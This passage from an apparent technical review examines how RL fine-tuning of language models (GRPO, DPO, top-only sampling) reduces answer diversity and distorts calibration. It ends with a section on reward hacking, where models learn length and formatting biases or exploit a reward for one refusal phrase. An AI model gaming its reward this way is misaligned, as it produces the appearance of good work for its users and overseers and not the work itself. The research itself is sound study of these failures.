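A weak KL penalty favours a policy that produces only valid outputs, in their original proportions, provided that the model can represent that policy. If it can't, the same penalty may favour a much narrower one. Dymetman compares two policies over five outputs, three of which are valid. The first keeps the valid outputs in their original proportions and produces a valid output 93% of the time. The second produces a single output 88% of the time and a valid output 98% of the time. When the penalty coefficient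 β is below about 0.064, the second policy has the higher objective value.

Sampling also shifts the ratios by chance, because a small group rarely contains the correct answers in their true proportions. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift in a small population and finds that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. If every answer were correct and each round set the policy's proportions to those of a group of eight, the chance that two random answers differ would fall by an eighth per round on average, and almost half of it would be gone after five rounds. With groups of 64, this would take about 44 rounds. Real updates are smaller, so variety is lost more slowly.

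Repeated gradient steps also push the policy steadily towards the most common answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, in a softmax model, the log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities grows, on average, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. Training to convergence on a fixed set of correct samples would eventually restore the original ratio, but sampling again after each step makes the wider ratio the new starting point.

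Rare answers eventually stop appearing. An answer with a probability of 1% has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight. In a small simulation with three correct answers, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on one of them even when all three started equally likely. To counter this, they added a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers, which raised accuracy over 64 attempts by up to 10 points on a competition benchmark.

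*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) predicts that training only on the top samples concentrates probability on whichever correct answer is already most likely, that GRPO preserves the ratios between correct answers apart from random drift, and that DPO makes their probabilities more equal. The GRPO result seems to contradict that of Lochab and colleagues, but the two analyses model a training step differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar let equally rewarded answers grow by the same percentage, whereas Lochab and colleagues use gradient steps on a separate logit for each answer, which move likely answers further. A language model's answers share parameters, so neither analysis describes it exactly.

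A graded reward reduces variety more directly. If a reward model scores A slightly above B, and both above C, A has the highest score in 98% of groups of eight and B in only 1.6%. A top-only update would almost eliminate B, although B is correct and scores nearly as high as A.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the update separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. They trained one version only on correct answers (positive-only), another only on wrong answers (negative-only), and two on both, one with GRPO and one with PPO. They then drew 256 answers to each test problem and estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

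| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100.0% |
| Positive-only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Negative-only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100.0% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% | 62.0% | 97.5% |
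| Weighted | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Positive-only training raised pass@1 on all three benchmarks, but on MATH its pass@k fell below the untrained model's from k = 4 onwards. Negative-only training matched or beat the untrained model at every k, and its pass@1 was close to GRPO's. The MATH results are the strongest evidence because the other two benchmarks are so small that one problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC23.

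Negative-only and positive-only training differed more on Qwen3-4B. Zhu and colleagues trained it with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off. Negative-only training brought its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the untrained model reached with thinking on. GRPO reached 93.9%. Positive-only training gave no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy dropped quickly with positive-only training and stayed near its original level with negative-only training. With GRPO and PPO, it was between the two.

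Zhu and colleagues explain the results with the softmax account. Lowering a wrong answer's probability raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely under the model, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Noise probably matters too, since positive-only and negative-only training have the same average update on fresh samples. When all eight sampled answers are correct, negative-only training does nothing, while positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever answers were sampled. Zhu and colleagues also made several updates per batch, so their samples weren't always fresh.

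The weighted method in the table trains on both correct and incorrect answers but gives correct ones only a tenth of the weight, so with eight rollouts, the weights sum to a negative number unless all eight are correct. It had the best or joint-best pass@k on MATH up to k = 64, and on AIME at every k above 1.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the total probability of all correct answers, so a model can lose every correct solution but one and keep the same score if p is unchanged. A fall at k = 256 means p has become very small on some problems. Pass@k can also change only if there are problems the model could start or stop solving, and Chaudhry's pass@64 comparison had few left for it to start solving.

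### When negative-only training fails

Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training degraded the model after several hundred gradient steps, but the weighted method did not. Later work found more serious failures.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO to train on both kinds of answer. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, negative-only training matched DAPO's pass@32 but did not exceed it. On a model that had already learned to reason from another model's answers, positive-only and negative-only training each made reasoning worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, negative-only training made no steady progress and ended in garbled text, because it kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. With positive-only training, the same model learned to guess the answer without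 working through the problem.

Tang and colleagues then varied the weights on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones worked best on validation problems. Zhu and colleagues had reduced the weight much further, to one-tenth.

They also tested which tokens within an answer affect entropy. Penalizing tokens the model was confident about raised entropy, while penalizing already unlikely tokens lowered it. Rewarding unlikely tokens in correct answers also raised entropy. This fits the softmax account, in which the effect of rewarding or penalizing a token depends on how likely it already is.

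Yu and colleagues scaled GRPO's positive advantages up or down by a factor of ten. Scaling them up made entropy collapse and hurt pass@k at large k. Scaling them down gave better pass@k than ordinary GRPO and matched the untrained model at k = 256, but training could become unstable when confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. To address this, they start with small positive advantages and restore them to full size as the model's average reward rises.

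*EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern outside mathematics, in open-ended question answering with Qwen3-8B. Positive-only training lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while negative-only training raised entropy and lengthened them.

### Differential smoothing

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2025) attributes the loss of variety to two biases. Selection bias means that training is more likely to reinforce a correct answer if the base model already gives it often, because training can only reward answers it has sampled. Reinforcement bias means that, once training has found every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to its original probability.

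The second bias can't by itself change the relative probabilities of correct answers. If the probability of correct answer A rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and that of correct answer B from 0.2 to 0.3, A gains twice as much, but the ratio is still 2. Exact conditioning preserves the ratio in the same way. Selection bias changes it because some correct answers are left out.

The proposed remedy, differential smoothing, adjusts the GRPO advantage using the answer's log-probability:

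- for a correct answer, A − γₚ log π(y)
- for a wrong answer, A + γₙ log π(y)

Here A is the ordinary advantage, and γₚ and γₙ are small constants. With γₚ = 0.03, a correct answer with a log-probability of −30 gains 0.9, while one with −10 gains 0.3. Rare correct answers therefore get more reinforcement. Rare wrong answers get a larger penalty, which is meant to improve accuracy without reducing variety among the correct ones.

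Gai and colleagues tested differential smoothing on mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In mathematics, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points over GRPO and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. With one attempt, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the untrained model, but with 8,192 attempts it scored 3.8 points lower. Differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher than the untrained model with one attempt and 1.6 points higher with 8,192.

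They also tested an entropy bonus, which encourages variety in both right and wrong answers. Its effect on pass@8 depended on how many distinct correct solutions a problem had.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

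A KL penalty has a similar drawback. It preserves variety by keeping the model close to the original, but this can also prevent the model from learning the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replay, which keeps training on correct solutions found earlier. On one task, a strong penalty preserved more variety than replay and gave a slightly higher pass@8 (82.5% against 79.7%). On a mathematics task, pass@8 was only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with replay.

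### How lost variety spreads between prompts

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that two models gave fewer distinct final answers during GRPO training than the untrained models gave in the same number of samples, even on problems not yet solved in training. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the untrained models did with the same number of samples. GRPO skips prompts whose answers are all wrong, so answers to unsolved problems would have stayed as varied as before if prompts were independent. Song and colleagues conclude that concentrating on answers to solved problems also narrows the search on unsolved ones.

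Their remedies classify each attempt by its final answer. One gives a bonus of 1/√N to an answer that has come up N times for that problem. The bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve test results. Subtracting a constant from it worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty once an answer has come up more than four times. Another remedy penalizes repeated answers within a group. In groups of eight, it raised the number of distinct answers to unsolved problems from 4.8 to 5.4 and left the number for solved problems at 2.3. It also preserved pass@k better at the end of training. Counting final answers doesn't measure whether the model can still reach the same answer in several ways.

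Problems that the model already solves also take up most of the training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight attempts has a pass@256 of almost 100% if one in eight is its true success rate. A lucky success can make a problem look easier than it is, but even a true rate of 1% gives a pass@256 of 92%. Further training on such problems can raise pass@256 very little, but it keeps concentrating the policy.

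Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. On one of them, OlympiadBench, the untrained model had a pass@256 of 78.5%. Training with equal weights on right and wrong answers lowered it to 68.7%. Zhu and colleagues' method, which reduces the weight on right answers, lowered it less, to 74.6%.

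Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight attempts raised pass@256 above that of the untrained model on both harder benchmarks. Every update in that experiment was meant to make wrong answers less likely. But Xiong and colleagues found that removing all-wrong groups greatly improved the training reward of a smaller Llama model. The two experiments used different models and measures. Making wrong answers to very hard problems less likely may help a model find a rare solution without making it more accurate on a typical attempt. Chen and colleagues' own method, which concentrates training on problems with few or no successes, shows this trade-off. On OlympiadBench it kept pass@256 at 78.5%, but its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

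## Does the policy still know how sure it is?

Training on selected samples can make a model overconfident even when every score is accurate. Adding the worst samples doesn't reliably fix this, and with forecasts it can cause overconfidence, because a ranking shows which forecast came closer to the outcome but not by how much. Full-group training has a similar weakness when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Most of the direct measurements are of full-group training, so the case against training on only the best samples, or on the best and worst, rests largely on arithmetic.

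### Two kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer, which users rarely see, or a probability it states, such as "I am 80% sure" or a forecast of 0.8. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that a model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly in the other.

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

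ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. If half the answers have confidence 0.9 but are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The expected score is lowest when p is the true probability, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.7 has an ECE of zero, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

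A third measure, AUROC (often shortened to AUC), fills that gap. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. It doesn't measure whether the confidence values themselves are accurate.

A model's answer probabilities and its stated confidence both tend to become less well calibrated between pretraining and release. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22 for answer probabilities and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages, while accuracy improved. Instruction tuning combines several training steps, so these figures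 don't show which step raised the error.

### What selection does to answer probabilities

The example below is this report's own calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. If the model says "yes" 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 60% of a set of yes/no questions, and a model that can't tell which ones says "yes" 60% of the time. Then 36% of its samples are a correct "yes" (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% are a correct "no" (0.4 × 0.4). A filter that keeps only right answers keeps 52% of the samples, and 69% of those are "yes". A model that learns to imitate them will say "yes" 69% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of "yes" by 1.5, so a second round raises this to 77% and ten rounds raise it to 99%, even though "yes" is still right for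 only 60% of the questions.

The inflation depends on how many answers the filter keeps from each question:

| Answers used for training | Share of "yes" after one round |
|---|---|
| The true answer to each question | 60% |
| Every right sample | 69% |
| One right sample from each group of eight | 60.4% |
| The highest-reward sample of eight, if the reward model always prefers "yes" | 99.9% |

When the filter keeps every right sample, questions where the model's usual answer is right supply more training examples than other questions. Keeping one right sample per question removes most of this imbalance, because a group of eight samples nearly always contains a right answer. Each question then counts about once, and the result is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers. The versions of RFT and RAFT that Chaudhry and Xiong and colleagues tested keep every right answer, so the imbalance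 can affect them more.

A reward model can harm calibration far more than a verifier can, because its scores aren't based on the actual outcome. If it scores "yes" slightly higher than "no" on all these questions, the highest-reward sample is "no" only when all eight samples are "no".

Imitating samples isn't harmful in itself. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on prompts that asked for random draws from mathematical distributions. One of its two methods trained on unselected samples from the intended distribution. Both methods brought the models' outputs much closer to the requested distributions, including for families of distributions not in the training data.

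A full-group update also inflates confidence if the reward is only right or wrong. If "yes" is right 60% of the time, always saying "yes" earns an average reward of 0.60, while saying it 60% of the time earns 0.52. Without standardization, the average full-group update on fresh samples matches the average update from keeping every right answer, so both move the model towards certainty.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trace overconfidence to this kind of reward. They argue that without a term that encourages variety, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct answer, even though a mixture of correct answers would earn the same reward.

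### Why ranking forecasts rewards exaggeration

Stated probabilities raise a different problem. In a second example calculated for this report, an event has a probability of 0.6, and the model produces two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9.

| | Event happens (60%) | Event doesn't happen (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Brier score of 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
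| Better forecast | 0.9, by 0.15 | 0.6, by 0.45 | 0.6, by 0.09 |

The accurate forecast's raw score is 0.09 higher on average, because it wins less often but by three times as much. A best-and-worst update with weights of +1 and −1 doesn't depend on the margin, so it makes the 0.9 forecast more likely in 60% of cases and less likely in 40%. On average, training therefore makes the exaggerated forecast more likely. The same thing happens when 0.99 is compared with 0.9, so training keeps raising the forecasts until they approach 1.

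Researchers who study forecasting contests knew of this problem before anyone trained language models this way. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. She can raise that to 80% by reporting a number above 0.9, because she then wins whenever the event happens. They prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can always give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest.

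Adding a third forecast, 0.3, to the example makes the differences between the updates clearer. The table shows the average weight on each forecast, with the negative Brier score as the reward.

| Forecast | Top-only | Best-and-worst | Full group, reward minus mean | Full group, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| 0.9 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.03 | +0.10 |

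The 0.6 forecast has the best expected score, but it is never the closest to the outcome, which is always 0 or 1. A top-only update therefore never trains on it, and instead trains the model to alternate between high and low forecasts. Subtracting the mean reward raises only the 0.6 forecast. Standardization still raises 0.6 the most in this group, but it also raises 0.9. The rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.30, against 0.20 when it does), so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty 0.9 gets when the event doesn't happen more than the gain it gets when the event does.

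Witkowski and colleagues use a lottery to restore forecasters' incentive to report honestly. Each forecaster's chance of winning depends on how far her score is above or below the average of the others. A training program could choose which sample to imitate in the same way. On average, each sample's weight would then equal a constant plus a multiple of its RLOO advantage, and the constant has no average effect on fresh samples. Top-only training could therefore avoid the bias by using a suitable lottery instead of always choosing the best sample, although nobody seems to have tested this on a language model.

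### Forecasting models trained on selected samples

Two projects trained forecasting models on selected samples, and neither isolates the effect on calibration.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, trained only on top-scoring samples. They generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning and kept those with a better Brier score than the average of human forecasters. They warned that this could cause overconfidence, so they also discarded any forecast more than 0.15 from the human average and moved the rest halfway towards it. For example, if the human average was 0.60 and the model's forecast was 0.75, the training target was 0.675. The filtering left 13,253 examples, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000.

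The finished system was well calibrated, and on validation questions most of its remaining error came from underconfidence. But it averaged three forecasts from the fine-tuned model with three from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, and averaging pulls forecasts away from the extremes. A system built partly on selected forecasts can therefore be calibrated when its developers guard against exaggeration, but we can't tell from this result how the selection would have affected calibration without those safeguards.

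Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, came closer to a pure best-and-worst update. They drew two different forecasts for each of 9,427 prediction-market questions, ranked them by distance from the outcome, and ran DPO on the pairs. When an event didn't happen, a 4% forecast therefore beat an 8% forecast, just as it would beat a 90% one. The DPO loss uses only the ranking, which squaring the distances doesn't change, although they suggest that the squared error in the Brier score limits overconfidence.

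Forecasts improved overall. The average Brier score fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for one 14-billion-parameter model and from 0.212 to 0.197 for another. Both very good and very bad forecasts became more common:

| Model | Brier score below 0.05, before and after | Brier score above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 21.0%, 35.7% | 7.3%, 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 23.2%, 32.8% | 7.5%, 8.5% |

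More extreme forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would better use of the evidence combined with a few confident mistakes. The study doesn't report ECE, which could help distinguish the two. Training also used a fixed set of pairs, and the pressure towards 0 and 1 could build up more over repeated rounds.

### GRPO can become overconfident too

The clearest evidence that discarding the size of errors harms calibration comes from a full-group method. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which is also a proper scoring rule.

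The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. The model was only a table of adjustable numbers that chose a forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. The second experiment used real laboratory data, and Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. Each training group had four forecasts.

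| Method | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without standardization | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial data, GRPO after training forecast 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy barely differed between methods because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed this overconfidence. Clipping made almost no difference on this data, even at very tight settings.

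Bereket and Leskovec explain the result by approximating the average standardized advantage of a forecast for an event with true probability p:

p · (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r₁ and r₀ are the forecast's rewards if the event does or doesn't happen, μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average rewards in those two cases, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations within a group. Without the divisions by σ₁ and σ₀, the formula gives the true advantage. Once most forecasts are above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, and dividing by it weakens the penalty for being confidently wrong. The forecasts then rise further, which strengthens the bias.

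They calculated a similar bias for a reward based on the Brier score but did not train a model with it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with such a reward on prediction-market questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without standardization, the share was 7.9%.

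These shares don't measure calibration directly, because extreme forecasts can be right. But after training on a larger set of mostly generated questions, the unstandardized version also had a lower ECE than the original model (0.054 against 0.089). That run included penalties for garbled text, which had appeared when Turtel and colleagues removed the standardization without other safeguards.

Training on the full group is therefore not safe by itself. In these experiments, the safe methods were those that preserve the size of each error, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO. The usual best-and-worst update discards more of that information than GRPO does, so it should be at least as vulnerable. However, neither study reports a comparable test using pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward samples in a group.

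### Fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on one model

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

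| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to one set of common-sense questions into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, average confidence in the second-lowest group rounded to 1.000, but only 54% of the answers were right. After fine-tuning, the same group had an average confidence of 0.61, and 61% of the answers were right.

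The fine-tuning labels make this result poor evidence for top-only training. On the multiple-choice tasks, the labels were the datasets' own correct answers, not answers selected from the model's samples. On mathematics and trivia, Xie and colleagues sampled from the model and used the first correct answer to each question, which by the earlier calculation comes close to training on true outcomes. They also trained the model to judge its own answers, using a mixture of right and wrong ones. A standard top-only method discards the wrong answers, so it has no such mixture to train on.

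The DPO run is also far from a best-and-worst update. Its rejected answers were random wrong options or, for mathematics and trivia, empty text.

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make models overconfident, but both methods lowered expected calibration error in this experiment. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to higher accuracy, which moved closer to the model's confidence, already near 1. The original model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that fine-tuning on correct labels can repair calibration.

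No published study seems to measure calibration after best-of-n distillation. The main tests of BOND, BoNBoN and variational best-of-n measured rewards, win rates and distance from the reference policy. Developers of large models rarely publish calibration results either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

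### Rising confidence and two remedies

Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's confidence during GRPO training on mathematics. On one year's AIME competition problems, its average probability-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Calibration also improved by the usual measure, with expected calibration error (ECE) falling from 0.311 to 0.248.

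They argue that this improvement is misleading because higher accuracy automatically lowers ECE. Their alternative measure counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula it should never exceed ECE, but the reported values do, so they probably use a different average, perhaps over the overconfident answers alone. The rise in confidence doesn't depend on this measure.

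#### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Earlier remedies add a calibration term to the reward for the whole answer. Ma and colleagues show that, for an overconfident model, the direction that improves accuracy then conflicts with the one that improves calibration. In their method, DCPO, the model writes its answer and then a confidence score. The answer's tokens get the usual GRPO advantage for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a separate advantage based on how close the score is to a target.

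| Method | Accuracy, five benchmarks | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, which adds a Brier term to the reward | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy is about four points lower than the best GRPO figure, while DCPO loses no accuracy on average. On the 2024 AIME, DCPO scored 41.6% and GRPO 42.5%, a difference too small to matter with 30 problems.

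DCPO's target for the confidence score combines whether the answer is correct with the share of correct answers in its group. In theory, the group's share matters because DCPO penalizes absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule for a right-or-wrong outcome. Scored only on correctness, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an average error of 0.48 if it reported 0.6 but only 0.40 if it reported 1. In practice, removing the group's share raised ECE only from 0.128 to 0.138, though accuracy fell by about two points.

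#### Giving more weight to misranked pairs

Wang, Lou and colleagues found another problem that removing standardization doesn't fix (*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). They trained mathematics models using GRPO with reward minus mean as the advantage, and defined confidence as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. As accuracy rose, AUC fell, so confidence became a worse guide to which of several answers to the same question was right.

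They attribute this to GRPO, which pushes the confidence of right and wrong answers apart equally hard whether or not the right answer already has the higher confidence. Their method, CAPO, weights each pair by σ(−gap/τ), where the gap is the right answer's confidence minus the wrong one's and τ is a constant. With τ = 0.5, a pair with a gap of −1 counts about seven times as much as one with a gap of +1. DPO's weight shrinks in a similar way, but it depends on how much the gap has changed since the reference policy, so it doesn't target pairs that are currently in the wrong order.

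On AIME 2025, CAPO's AUC was 0.78 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for GRPO. Wang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than GRPO's. When a separate procedure used confidence to choose among several answers, the larger model solved 38.3% of the AIME problems from two years instead of 33.3%, a gain of three problems out of 60. AUC measures only ranking, so these results don't show whether a confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

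CAPO also skips correct answers that the original model finds very unlikely, on the grounds that many are lucky guesses. Without this rule and a matching one for wrong answers, accuracy stalled early or declined. Differential smoothing treats unlikely correct answers the opposite way to preserve variety, so a developer who wants both variety and reliable confidence may have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

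## Which behaviours are reinforced by accident?

Every answer has traits that the reward was never meant to measure, such as its length, layout and particular reasoning steps. Training can make such a trait more common either because the reward favours it by mistake or merely because it was present in the samples used for training. Giving low-reward samples a negative weight reduces the second problem, but the model learns a real bias in the reward under all three updates.

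### The covariance rule

Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each answer y by 1 + η(w(y) − w̄), where w(y) is the answer's weight, w̄ is the average weight and η is a small step size. Let t(y) be 1 for answers that have a certain trait and 0 for the others. Multiplying each probability by t(y) and adding them up gives the change in the share of answers with the trait:

change = η · Cov(t, w)

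If a fraction p of answers have a trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the average weight of answers with the trait minus the average weight of answers without it. The rule is exact for the best-of-n target, where η is 1 and w is n · Q^(n−1). It is only approximate for a real language model, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

Under the rule, a trait spreads if it tends to occur in high-reward answers, even if it doesn't cause the reward. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a trait the policy never shows can't spread, and a rare one spreads slowly at first.

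### An example with a small bias

Suppose half of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, and a list adds 0.2 standard deviations to the reward without making the answer better. In groups of 8, lists then appear in about 57% of the highest-reward answers and 43% of the lowest-reward ones. In groups of 64, they appear in about 62% of the highest-reward answers.

Chance also changes these shares. With 100 prompts there are only 100 winners, so if half of all answers have a trait unrelated to reward, the share of winners with that trait has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Roughly one such trait in twenty will be at least 10 points too common or too rare among the winners. Answers have many traits, so some will be this far off by chance.

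The table compares the three updates after scaling each one to raise average reward by one standard deviation over 100 prompts. The figures are calculated from the covariance rule, not measured.

| Update | Rise in lists due to the bias | Chance variation, groups of 8 | Bias over chance, groups of 8 | Bias over chance, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-only | 5 points | 3.5 points | 1.4 | 2.3 |
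| Best-and-worst | 5 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Full group | 5 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 | 7.9 |

The second column is the same for every update, so a given gain in reward brings the same increase in lists, whichever samples the program trains on. The updates differ only in how much random drift comes with that gain. Using the worst answer cuts the drift by almost a third, and using the full group cuts it by almost half.

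Adding prompts has the same effect. A top-only update would need about 340 prompts to match the ratio the full group reaches with 100. With 10,000 prompts, chance moves the winners' share by only half a point, while the bias still moves it by 7 points. Unlike a biased reward, chance drift is therefore mainly a problem for small training sets.

### Traits the reward really favours

Length and formatting are the best-known examples. In slides for a 2025 conference, Google DeepMind explains how ordinary reward-model training produces such biases. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the reward model can't easily distinguish features that suit that prompt from features that raters like on any prompt, such as length, markdown and emojis. This bias may explain some of the growth in length that Gui and colleagues saw with DPO and IPO, but they didn't separate its effect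 from that of contrastive losses, which tend to move probability to long answers.

A rare trait can become dominant if its weight is high enough. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model's judgement of them is the reward. Before training, the researchers sorted the student's answers into ten equal groups by the average advantage the teacher gave them, then measured each group's accuracy, answer length, and rates of severe repetition and of hitting the length limit. In the setting where training later collapsed, the teacher gave high advantages to a few broken answers, and training made these more common. Masking the broken answers during training let the student recover. A student that started from a cleaner distribution avoided the collapse, as the factor p(1 − p) would suggest.

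#### Full-group methods learn the bias too

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to either answer or refuse questions about images. They tested three full-group methods with an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model then judged how many of the trained models' outputs exploited the reward.

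| Method | Outputs that exploited the reward |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO, 2-billion-parameter model | 67.2% |
| DAPO, 8-billion-parameter model | 45.5% |

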